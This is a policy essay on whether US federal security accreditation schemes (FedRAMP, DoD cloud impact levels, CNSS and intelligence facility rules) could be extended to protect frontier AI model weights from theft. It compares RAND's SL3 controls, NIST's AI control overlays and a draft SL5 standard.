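# Extending Federal Security Accreditation to Frontier AI Model Weights

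## What federal security accreditation is and why model weights fall outside it

Federal security accreditation is the process by which a US government official decides, based on an assessment, that a computer system or building is secure enough for government information. Accreditation is the general word for a decision that agencies give different names. An agency issues an "authorization to operate" for a system. FedRAMP, which reviews cloud services for civilian agencies, grants a "certification". Intelligence agencies "accredit" the rooms where they handle their most closely held material. The rules protect information that the government owns or that others handle for it. Several proposals would extend them to the weights of the most capable AI models, which private companies own and keep on machines they own or rent.

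### Model weights and what a thief gains

A language model is a very long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts to improve the outputs. The weights encode what the model can do, and they are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. A study of weight theft by RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, reported that the leading models' files were terabytes in size at the time.

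The study concentrates on weights, rather than training data or source code, because the weights embody the expensive inputs to training, namely computing power, data and accumulated techniques. Developers often gather training data from public sources, and the architecture, meaning the structure of the model before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs but still has to pay to run the model, at a cost the study estimated in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

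A developer ordinarily controls a model by keeping it on its own servers, where it can filter and log requests, close an abuser's account or withdraw the model altogether. None of those controls apply to a stolen copy. After a breach, a company can change its passwords and patch its software, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights, and whoever holds one can make more. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A stolen model falls behind the frontier as newer ones appear, but it keeps its capabilities, including any dangerous ones. Once a developer deliberately publishes its weights, there is no point in guarding particular copies, so accreditation is relevant only to weights that a developer keeps closed.

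### Five levels of protection

In the study, RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to their money, staff, expertise and existing access, and defined a security level meant to stop each class.

| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort (OC2) | Individual professional hackers; capable groups pursuing low-priority targets |
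| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Well-known criminal hacker groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

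To decide which defenses belong at each security level, the researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff of frontier AI companies. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The researchers then assigned each defense to the lowest level whose attacker could realistically use the method it blocks, meaning a score above 1. Eight of the 38 methods were infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for state operations. Defending against such attacks accounts for much of the increase in cost from SL3 to SL4.

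Each level has two parts, an outcome (the attacker fails) and a benchmark (a list of measures that experts considered the minimum for that outcome). Whether the measures would achieve the outcome is a matter of judgment. RAND described the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024 and thought that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

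Federal standards already appear in these benchmarks. SL3 includes the Defense Department's requirements for its contractors' networks, SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP's High standard, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. Each federal standard is one entry in a much longer list, so a company could meet it and still fall short of the level.

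### The steps of accreditation

The common procedure is the Risk Management Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its seven steps are prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize, and monitor.

Take an agency that wants to run a database of disability claims. It first categorizes the system. Officials list the types of information the database will hold and ask, for each type, how much damage would follow if outsiders read it (a loss of confidentiality), if somebody altered it (integrity) or if it became unavailable. A limited adverse effect counts as low impact, a serious one as moderate, a severe or catastrophic one as high. The result is a triple, for example (moderate, moderate, low). Civilian agencies then collapse the triple to its highest value:

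system impact = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

This rule, the "high water mark", makes the claims database a moderate system. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which writes the rules for military, intelligence and classified systems, declined to adopt it. Its *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSSI 1253, 2014) keeps the three values separate. This gives 27 possible categories instead of three, so a system can have strict confidentiality controls without the strictest availability controls if its secrets matter greatly but its uptime does not.

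The category determines the baseline, a preset selection of controls from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue. (FedRAMP notes that the catalogue's Release 5.2.0 dates from August 2025.) A control is a single requirement, such as logging access or screening staff. If the system is of a special kind, the agency adds an overlay, a documented set of additions and removals for systems of that kind. Each CNSS overlay comes with questions for determining whether it applies. The agency then tailors the controls to the individual system. It may drop a control only for a specific, risk-based reason, and must explain in writing why it has neither implemented nor replaced a control.

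Once the controls are in place, an assessor tests whether they work as described and reports any weaknesses to an authorizing official, a senior person who answers for the agency's operations. The official weighs the remaining risk against the need for the system and decides whether to sign the authorization. By signing, the official accepts the known risk on the agency's behalf but does not guarantee that attacks will fail. The system is then monitored for as long as it runs, because software, staff and threats change.

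The Defense Department, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, has been revising this procedure. In 2025 it announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, replaces the framework with five phases and emphasizes automation and continuous monitoring. But the DoD CIO's official chart, *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, matches the new phases to the old steps. Design covers preparing, categorizing and selecting, while build, test, onboarding and operations correspond to implementing, assessing, authorizing and monitoring, respectively. The department's instruction on the older framework was also still listed in November 2025, after the announcement, in the *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), a register of policies kept by CSIAC, a Pentagon information center.

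### Civilian cloud, defense cloud and national security systems

Three bodies of rules apply this procedure to different holders of government information, and the stricter ones build on the others.

**FedRAMP.** Before FedRAMP began in 2011, every agency that wanted to use a commercial cloud service had to assess it separately. Under the program, a provider undergoes one assessment and many agencies reuse the results, but each agency still decides for itself whether to authorize the service. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP said it replaced the word "authorization" with "certification" because people confused the agencies' decisions with its own. The same rules replaced the Low, Moderate and High grades with Classes B, C and D, and added Class A for providers working toward a higher class. The "third-party assessment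 organization", or 3PAO, is now an "independent assessor". When a document written before mid-2026 refers to FedRAMP High, the nearest equivalent is Class D.

FedRAMP has two types of certification. The older, Rev5, relies mainly on documented plans, and the newer, 20x, mainly on measured outcomes. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the new rules bind every participant from January 1, 2027, and applications for new Rev5 certifications end on June 11, 2027. FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification at Class C only on November 2, 2026, and the Class D pilot had not begun when the rules launched in June. Anyone who models a regime for AI developers on "FedRAMP High" is therefore copying a standard whose Rev5 route closes to new applications within months, while the 20x route replacing it has barely opened.

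The Defense Department assigns cloud services an impact level (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets out four levels. IL2 covers unclassified information that needs no special control, and IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. IL5 adds unclassified national security systems, and IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. The department merged levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them. Information above Secret falls under other policies. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, a vendor's guide, lists a later release of the requirements, dated December 2025, with the same four levels.

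The defense levels build on FedRAMP. A provider submits its FedRAMP results, DISA adds defense-specific controls, and a successful provider receives a "provisional authorization" on which individual military users base their own decisions. *DISA Streamlines Approach to Cloud Authorizations*, in HSToday, reports a blanket authorization that lets military users put data at the lowest level, IL2, on any service with FedRAMP's Moderate authorization, with no added controls. Data at the highest level, IL6, must sit on dedicated infrastructure in facilities approved for classified processing, according to STIG Viewer (2024), a site that republishes defense security requirements. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists its ordinary eastern and western US regions at IL2, a separate government region at IL4 and IL5, and a Secret Region at IL6.

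CNSSI 1253 governs national security systems and is based on a more severe threat than the civilian baselines are. CNSS assumes that insiders threaten the organization, that advanced attackers are targeting its systems, and that some of those attackers may already be inside. RAND makes a similar assumption from SL3 upward, which helps explain why proposals for strong weight security draw on this branch of accreditation. The CNSS baselines alone do not cover classified information, so an agency that handles it must add further controls, normally through an overlay.

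Intelligence agencies also follow two directives from the Director of National Intelligence. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 governs how an official accepts the risk of an information system. ICD 705 sets requirements for the physical space, called a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), including its walls, doors, locks, alarms and soundproofing. A computer that processes compartmented intelligence and the room that houses it need separate approvals.

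Separately from these three branches, the Defense Department uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check contractors' own business networks when they hold defense information. CMMC has three levels, and the second draws on NIST SP 800-171, a shorter list of requirements for private organizations that hold controlled unclassified information. The new risk construct leaves CMMC in place, according to Akin's *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (2025). CMMC is the existing scheme closest to the proposals because it covers a private company's own systems, but it does so only to protect the government's information.

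### The government-information trigger

All of these schemes apply to government information or to work done on an agency's behalf. A frontier developer owns its weights and uses its training cluster for its own business, so under current rules the schemes normally cover neither.

All the branches define their scope by a connection to government systems or information. The federal information security statute, as quoted in DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016), covers systems that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization runs "on behalf of an agency". Defense policy, as quoted in DISA's 2025 guide, covers all technology that "receives, processes, stores, displays, or transmits DOD information". For civilian cloud services, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) covers whatever is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect its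 confidentiality, integrity or availability. The program's glossary (FedRAMP, 2026) limits federal customer data to material that agencies own and supply to the service. Schellman, a firm that performs these assessments, tells clients that a service that neither touches federal data nor could affect it can stay out of scope, and that FedRAMP does not want providers to spend money hardening it.

RAND distinguished five settings in which weights need protection: the training run, the research environment, internal use, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installation at another organization's site. If a developer sells a civilian agency access to its model, the servers that answer the agency's staff handle federal customer data, so they fall within the assessment, and their controls also protect the copy of the weights stored there. The training cluster and the research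 machines may hold the same weights, but they fall outside the assessment because no agency has sent them any data. Protecting one copy well does little good while a less secure one exists, because a thief would go after that one instead. Less secure copies of sensitive data are one of the 38 attack routes on RAND's list.

The existing scope rule covers anything likely to affect the integrity of federal data, which gives some support for a wider boundary to protect against sabotage, since someone who tampered with a model during training could corrupt the answers an agency later receives. The rule gives very little support for a wider boundary to prevent theft, because copying the weights leaves the agency's data unchanged. A developer also can't get its other systems certified by volunteering them. FedRAMP allows a provider to describe them in a supplement to its package, but the provider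 must mark them as separate, and they do not become certified.

The same definition determines what a provider must report after a breach. FedRAMP's glossary defines a reportable incident as one that affects or is likely to affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If an intruder stole the weights from the servers an agency uses, the company would probably have to report it, because the intruder would have come so close to the agency's data. On a plain reading of the rule, the company would not have to report a theft of the weights from a research cluster, even if it held the highest class of certification.

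By the same logic, federal rules do cover particular copies of a model in particular places. If a developer installs a copy in a cloud region approved for Secret data, that copy comes under the IL6 rules. If an agency hires a developer to operate a system for it, or supplies sensitive data for further training, federal rules cover the machines involved because of the agency's interest in them.

Even with a wider trigger, the procedure would still measure harm in a way that poorly fits the theft of model weights. The impact categories rate what a loss would do to an organization's operations and assets and to individuals. CNSS also tells agencies to count a loss as moderate or high only where it exceeds what the mission expects. An agency that uses a commercial model can lose very little when someone steals the weights, because its data is intact and the service keeps running. The theft harms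 the developer's business and whoever the thief later attacks with the model's help. An official might generously count those victims as "individuals", but the official who signs an authorization answers for one agency's mission, and no agency has the protection of a private company's weights as its mission in that sense. Somebody would have to give an official that responsibility, along with a scale of harm that counts people outside the agency, before the first step of the procedure could produce a meaningful category for a set of weights.

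## The case for an AI overlay on the federal control catalogue

An overlay would give model weights their own security requirements without a new rulebook. It lists the controls from the federal catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, that matter for one kind of system, and specifies only where they need different settings, more explanation or additions. RAND took this approach in a set of controls for protecting weights, published in August 2026. NIST, which maintains the catalogue, has been working since 2025 on a series of overlays for AI systems in general.

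Both projects concern control selection, the third of accreditation's seven steps. They also offer a way around a problem with the second step, categorization, which rates harm to an agency's mission and so gives no sensible rating for a private company's weights. An overlay can adjust one of the preset baselines, but it can also be derived independently of any baseline, as NIST (2026) explains in an outline for its own series. Whoever writes the overlay can then start with the thief they want to stop, without an official first having to decide whether the weights are a moderate or a high system.

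### Reasons to reuse the catalogue

Many of the ways to steal weights are ordinary ways of breaking into a company, and the catalogue already has controls for patching, staff screening, logging and locked doors. These controls work in much the same way whether they protect weights or payroll records. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) make a similar point about AI systems generally in *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*, a set of NIST webinar slides. They expect the controls for AI to be "largely similar" to those for any other software, and note that many organizations know the catalogue and may already be applying it.

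The catalogue also has a companion document, SP 800-53A, which sets out what assessors should examine, whom they should ask and what they should test for each control. Pillitteri and Vassilev complain that guidance on AI security is often very general, and they want guidelines that different assessors can apply consistently. With an overlay, assessors keep the existing procedures for every control it leaves alone and need new ones only for what it changes. A standard written from scratch would require a full set of new procedures and training for the people who use them.

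Some developers would also start with controls already in place. A company that holds a Rev5 certification from FedRAMP has already implemented many of the catalogue's controls on the servers its federal customers use. Companies that follow other security standards can often match their existing work to the catalogue. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) lists published mappings between SP 800-53 and several of these standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. A developer can use such a mapping to find which controls it already has and which are missing. A mapping only shows that two requirements are similar, so an assessor would still have to check the controls on the machines that hold the weights.

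Other organizations have chosen the same starting point. DoD has issued guidance on tailoring security controls to AI systems from acquisition to disposal. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the federal government, recommends SP 800-53 controls against AI-specific threats in its SAFE-AI report. That report discusses at length organizations that acquire a model from outside and cannot easily tell what risks come with it. The general-purpose AI profile deals more directly with the security of a frontier developer's own weights. It recommends that developers protect unreleased weights with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a rough equivalent, or the catalogue's high-impact baseline. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, from the think tank IAPS, went further and asked NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to develop a detailed catalogue of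 controls for frontier developers.

An overlay suits weights better than some of a developer's other secrets. In a report on protecting "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, RAND points out that a company can gather its weights in one place and secure them, while insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A security control has to apply to something identifiable, and a developer can list every copy of its weights and every account that can read them, which an assessor can then check. Nobody can make a comparable list of the places where a training technique exists. An overlay for weights would therefore protect the finished model much better than the knowledge of how to make another.

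### How an overlay changes a control

A control in the catalogue consists of a requirement, often with blanks for the organization to fill in, and a discussion that explains it. For example, dual authorization, AC-3(2), requires two authorized people to approve certain actions before the system carries them out. The organization decides which privileged commands or other actions this covers, so a company could meet the requirement by listing only something trivial, such as deleting old backups. It could also skip the control, because none of NIST's baselines includes it, even the high one.

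To stop a single employee from stealing a model, an overlay could add dual authorization to the required controls. It could then fill in the control's blank with the actions that need two approvals, perhaps exporting weights from the cluster, decrypting a stored copy and giving a new person permission to read one. It could also extend the control's discussion to cover difficult cases. A training job reads and writes the weights constantly, so requiring two people to approve each read would halt the work. The overlay might instead let them approve the job once, and limit where the job can send its output. It might also require approvers to come from different teams, so that a manager cannot simply tell a subordinate to approve.

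After these changes, an assessor can pick an export from the logs, check for the two approvals, and then try to export a file with only one approval. Under the catalogue's original sentence, she could have tested only whether the company followed its own list.

NIST's January 2026 outline contains entries of this kind for predictive AI, meaning systems that forecast or classify rather than generate text. Each entry records whether the control is already in the moderate baseline, which phases of the model's life it applies to, what NIST assumes is already in place, and what NIST has changed. Three of the entries are relevant to protecting weights.

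| Control | In the moderate baseline | What the overlay would change |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-06) | Yes | Extends the discussion to services and AI agents as well as people; suggests limiting each service account to specific datasets, model artifacts and computing resources |
| Vulnerability monitoring and scanning (RA-05) | Yes | Fills in the blank for when to scan: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on risk |
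| Prevent exfiltration (SC-07(10)) | No | Adds the control; suggests testing whether an attacker could feed in data that makes the model give up more information |

NIST worked out eleven entries in the outline as examples, six of which add controls from outside the moderate baseline. All eleven revise the discussion text that accompanies a control, but only one sets a parameter that the catalogue leaves blank, and none rewrites a requirement. The discussion text in SP 800-53 is explanatory, so an assessor cannot fail a company for ignoring it. An overlay therefore binds a company through the controls it adds and the parameters it sets. NIST describes the list as incomplete and has invited suggestions, including for new controls, so the finished overlays may be stricter than the examples.

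### RAND's controls for Security Level 3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on August 25, 2026, is much closer to an overlay for weights. It proposes 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53 to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders, the attackers that define SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. The controls address 31 "high-feasibility" attack vectors, and RAND designed them so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. RAND initiated the work itself and funded it from its own income and philanthropic gifts, and no federal agency has endorsed the list. The list can still serve as an overlay because, according to Pillitteri and Vassilev, any interested group can write one.

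The federal baselines are based on the harm that a loss would do, while RAND works from how this class of thief would get at the weights and which controls would block each route. The figure of 31 attacks is slightly higher than RAND's 2024 list allows, because eight of the 38 attacks on that list were feasible only for states, leaving at most 30 for criminals and insiders. Either the list or the way of judging feasibility must have changed since.

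The 262 controls average between eight and nine per attack, though a single control can block several attacks and most attacks call for several controls. Using several controls against one risk is normal for the catalogue. Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrate NIST's method with the deliberate corruption of a model, for which they list eleven controls and indicate that there are more. To copy weights, an insider has to find a machine that holds them, get permission to read them, move a very large file and avoid notice, and the defender has a separate chance to stop the theft at each stage.

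NIST's high baseline contains 370 controls and enhancements (numbered additions to controls), and its moderate baseline contains 287. If RAND counts the same way, SL3, with 262 entries, must leave out at least 108 from the high baseline and at least 25 from the moderate one. It leaves out more if any of the 262 come from outside the baselines, as dual authorization would. RAND therefore chose a different set of controls for SL3 instead of adding AI controls to the high baseline. This is consistent with the 2024 scale, which includes compliance with FedRAMP's High standard only at SL4.

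A standard against theft can reasonably omit some federal controls. The federal baselines protect availability as well as confidentiality, and a spare processing site that keeps a service running through a flood does not prevent theft and may add another copy of the weights to guard. Because of these omissions, SL3 would not substitute for existing certificates. A developer that sells to agencies would still need the controls in the relevant FedRAMP class, and would have to maintain both sets of controls on any machine that serves an agency and also stores weights.

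The general-purpose AI profile suggests using the high baseline itself, which assessors could do immediately. But the baseline does not include dual authorization, so a developer could satisfy it and still let one engineer export a model alone. It also does not help identify where the weights are or which actions on them are dangerous. RAND's version is more useful here because it is built around the weights and the ways of stealing them.

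Much of what such a list adds for AI is a plain statement of what each control protects. A separate RAND guide sets out controls specifically for model weights. One is to encrypt the weights and allow only authorized personnel to reach them, and another is to restrict access by role and privileges. The guide links both to the threat of model theft. A bank's security staff would recognize these measures but would not know that weights sit unencrypted in the memory of the chips that run the model, or that researchers routinely make intermediate copies during training. An overlay has to state how familiar controls apply in those places, or a company can encrypt its archive and leave the working copies unprotected.

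RAND's summary of the SL3 study presents the controls and a timetable for introducing them, but mentions no assessor, certificate or enforcing agency. RAND took up enforcement in a separate 2025 report, which draws on compliance regimes in the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors. For now, a company that announces it has reached SL3 would be relying on its own assessment. Outside assessment would be easier to organize later because each control comes from SP 800-53, which has existing assessment procedures, but someone would still have to appoint the assessors and decide what happens to a company that fails.

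It is also unclear how far developers have to go. A newsletter essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, judges security at frontier AI companies to be broadly equivalent to SL3 already. If that is right, the six to 12 months would go largely into documentation and repairs, and the overlay's main benefit would be proof of that security. If it is wrong, the companies have gaps that outsiders have not seen. A judgment of broad equivalence cannot settle the matter, because a company may have 250 of the 262 controls and lack the one that would stop an attacker. Checking each control would settle it, so it is worth doing even if the essay seems right.

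### NIST's overlay project

NIST has the authority that RAND lacks, since the catalogue and the baselines are its own publications. It released a concept paper for its overlays in August 2025 under the name Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. In October 2026 the project became NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, or COSIS, because an executive order of September 29 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not widen the project to some more powerful class of machine. NIST left its earlier documents unaltered, and the five proposed use cases are:

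- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The first four use cases concern organizations that use AI, and only the last is aimed directly at the companies that build it. Developers will get their own volume, NISTIR 8605C, which the January outline places after the volumes on predictive and generative AI. NIST lists model weights among the components the overlays will cover, alongside training data and configuration settings. It aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information in each use case, so theft of weights falls within the project's stated purpose.

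The overlay material so far gives theft little attention. NIST's method is to describe a use case, assess the risks that AI brings to it, choose and adjust controls for those risks, and compare the result with what the organization already does. Pillitteri and Vassilev's examples of generative AI risks include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a text redirect a model, but not the copying of weight files. The January outline ties its controls to a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, which is a natural starting point for someone worried about how a model can go wrong in use. RAND starts from a list of ways to steal weights, which leads to a different selection of controls.

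The two business cases in the outline also make it less relevant to frontier developers. In one, a company analyzes sensor readings to predict equipment failures, and in the other, an employer scans resumes to predict which candidates will do well. Theft of either model would embarrass its owner and might expose sensitive data, but nobody could use the model to attack a power grid.

The entry on preventing exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data, shows the effect of this choice. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance but not to training, because it assumes that exfiltration may have less impact during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it there. Its main concern is that outsiders could use the running system to extract information about the model or its data, then use that information to mount better attacks. For a frontier developer, nearly the opposite assumption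 holds, because the training cluster contains the newest weights, often of an unreleased model, and their theft would itself be a disaster. The developers' volume would need a version of this control that applies from the training run onward.

The starting baseline has the same problem. The outline assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact and that the organization has already implemented the moderate baseline, so the overlay adds what is specific to AI. Moderate is a fair guess for predictive maintenance but hard to defend for weights that could help somebody carry out a major cyberattack, and the general-purpose AI profile points developers of unreleased models to the high baseline instead. NIST plans to put the assumption in the overview volume for the whole series, so it would carry over to the developers' volume unless NIST changes it. NIST may well do so, since it marks the assumption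 for review and specifically asks for alternatives.

The work is also behind schedule. NIST planned to publish public drafts of the overview and the predictive AI volume by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended on June 30, and to finish every volume in 2027 if resources allow. On October 20, 2026, the latest document on the project's page was still the January outline. In the meantime, NIST released a separate draft on AI data centers, SP 800-239. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, which discusses that draft, notes that NIST's voluntary publications have often become procurement requirements. Developers therefore have reason to take the overlays seriously even while they are voluntary.

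NIST could shorten the wait by using RAND's list as the starting point for the developers' volume. The list is already written in the catalogue's terms, and NIST is asking for contributions. NIST would then have to decide how to handle the moderate baseline, which it assumes every organization has in place, because RAND's 262 controls appear to omit part of it. The simplest answer is to require both sets of controls for systems that handle government information, and only RAND's for a developer's other systems.

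### The attackers that SL3 leaves out

SL3 is not meant to stop leading states. RAND leaves that to SL4 and SL5. This is a serious limit for a federal scheme, because the national security case for guarding weights rests heavily on what a hostile government could do with them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that frontier models may now rival some of the most sophisticated cyber attackers, and that a large jump in capabilities relevant to biological weapons or pandemics is plausible within six to 12 months. RAND also allows six to 12 months for putting SL3 in place, so a developer could finish the work just as its models became much more valuable to a state.

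Proponents reply that developers should do what they can now. RAND built its list for feasible, incremental adoption, and its 2024 study judged SL5 unattainable at the time. The measures for the higher levels also interfere with normal work. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for running trained models at SL5 with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but researchers who change their code every day could not work under those conditions. If the choice for their machines is between SL3 soon and SL5 at some unknown date, SL3 is plainly better.

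SL3 would also give some protection against states, although it would not stop a determined one, which has other routes that SL3 is not meant to block. Intelligence services use stolen passwords and unpatched servers when those are enough, and closing these easy routes forces them onto slower and riskier ones. Dual authorization obstructs a lone employee equally well whether a criminal gang or a foreign government is paying him. Preventing criminals from stealing weights also prevents them from selling those weights to a state that would rather not be caught stealing them itself.

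The reply is convincing about what to do first, but it depends on someone doing the rest. Controls from the catalogue can build on one another, and the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also uses an overlay on SP 800-53, so a developer's SL3 records would remain useful at a higher level. But while a company can tighten its access rules in a month, it cannot easily move a data center or replace its chips with ones designed to keep weights encrypted. If developers leave every decision about state attackers until they have finished SL3, they may spend the intervening year building facilities that can never reach the next level.

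Accreditation could also give false comfort. Buyers and members of Congress who hear that a developer has passed a federal security assessment will probably not ask which attackers the assessors had in mind. The FedRAMP classes and the Defense Department's impact levels don't identify those attackers, because they describe the government's data and its uses. RAND's levels are defined by the type of attacker. An SL3 certificate should name that type on its first page and state plainly that the controls are not meant to withstand a leading intelligence service.

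## The case for a standard built from the rules for classified systems

Some proponents start from the highest level of RAND's scale, where the attacker is a leading state that has made one company's model a top priority. They argue that only the government's rules for classified systems adequately account for such an attacker, and that developers must start adopting them early because the buildings and chips take years to plan. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out this view in the most detail. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group of security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators.

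### The attacker and the timetable

The task force plans for an operation by about 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, a state's infrastructure, and knowledge years ahead of anything public. Ordinary good practice is not enough against them. They could exploit unreported flaws in promptly patched software, defeat an encrypted cable by tampering with the encryption device on its way from the factory, or get around a locked server room by picking up the machines' radio emissions from outside. Military and intelligence agencies have rules against each of these methods, which is the main reason to borrow from those rules.

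For a state with such a large budget, stealing model weights makes more sense as a way to catch up than as a way to save money. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a state that only wanted to save money might do better to train its own. The agenda suggests that theft could erase years of technological advantage, but IAPS's *After Mythos* (2026) puts China only seven to eight months behind the US frontier, which would make the gain smaller.

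In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that protection still matters when a rival has nearly caught up, because the rival then has more reason to commit sabotage. She expects progress to speed up so sharply once AI systems do much of the research that improves AI that a setback of weeks could decide who leads. An evenly matched rival could then gain a great deal by corrupting the other side's model or training data. Her argument depends on this forecast, but it explains why the draft protects what goes into a model as well as what comes out.

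The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, presumably not counting the leaks of the Meta and Mistral models as theft. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, since copying a file leaves the original in place and an intelligence service would have reason to keep a theft secret. But proponents are still reasoning from states' capabilities rather than from known thefts. Thiergart's own guess in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Even the upper end of that range is well short of SL5.

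The timetable follows from the kind of defenses involved, since a company can't buy a shielded building or a redesigned chip in an emergency. RAND warned in 2024 that sufficient security might require investments "starting today". According to *About*, the draft's page on its makers (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force, founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that housed the project, gives a gloomier forecast that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research.

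The task force calls its aim "optionality". A developer would pay for suitable buildings and chips now, and accept the strict working rules only if its models came to need them. The buildings and chips are expensive even if the developer never adopts the rules, and a developer that pays for them is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't.

### What the draft borrows and what it leaves for later

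The draft is version 0.1, dated March 2026. The task force updated its web edition on June 4, 2026, without changing the version number. The draft contains 43 controls in ten families of the NIST catalogue, compared with RAND's 262 for SL3, although SL5 is meant to stop a much stronger attacker. The list is shorter because the drafters included only measures with long lead times. They expect a complete SL5 to also include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

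Those remaining controls are to come from IL6, the Defense Department's level for Secret data. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a prototype tool for choosing controls, breaks IL6 down into FedRAMP High; CNSSI 1253; an overlay for classified information; and the Defense Department's additions to FedRAMP. If two conflict, the one later in the list takes precedence. SL5 would start from the combined set, change some selections, and add new controls.

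The draft does not yet contain the detailed mapping from IL6 to SL5. Until it does, nobody can list every control that SL5 requires, estimate their total cost or assess a company against the full standard. The mapping will also have to account for FedRAMP's new classes. IL6 should suit weights well in one respect, because CNSSI 1253 rates confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. The task force could therefore require the strictest protection against theft and tampering without also requiring that a research cluster never go down.

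The physical rules are more developed. They draw on ICD 705, which sets the rules for SCIFs, and on related rules for cables and emissions.

| Subject | Existing rule | SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Building | ICD 705 and its companion standard, ICS 705-1 | An unbroken barrier of walls, floor and ceiling, with soundproofing; no windows unless safety codes require them |
| Alarm response | ICD 705: 5 minutes where material sits outside approved containers, 15 where it is locked away | The same times |
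| Stray signals | TEMPEST, the government's rules against electromagnetic eavesdropping | Radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices |
| Cables leaving the secure area | CNSSI 7003: hardened, alarmed conduit, which SCIFs need only for unencrypted traffic | The same conduit for all traffic from machines that handle weights, encrypted or not |
| Encryption between sites | FedRAMP: federally validated cryptography | A higher level of validation, and two devices from different suppliers in series |

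In the last two rows, the drafters depart from the rules they borrowed. They require two unrelated encryption devices because a state may know of a flaw in one, or have planted it, but is less likely to have done so in both. They are more lenient about approval and would let a company's own security officer certify the building, whereas a government official accredits a SCIF.

### The network and the weight enclaves

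The draft divides a developer's premises into Red Zones, built to the ICD 705 standard, and Black Zones, which have no network path to protected information. Any machine that can reach protected information over a network must be in a Red Zone. These machines form the SL5 Network, which has no connection to any outside network. Red Zones can be in several places, so an office in a city could belong to the same network as a distant data center. Thiergart warned in 2025 that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside their machines, and under this arrangement they would not have to.

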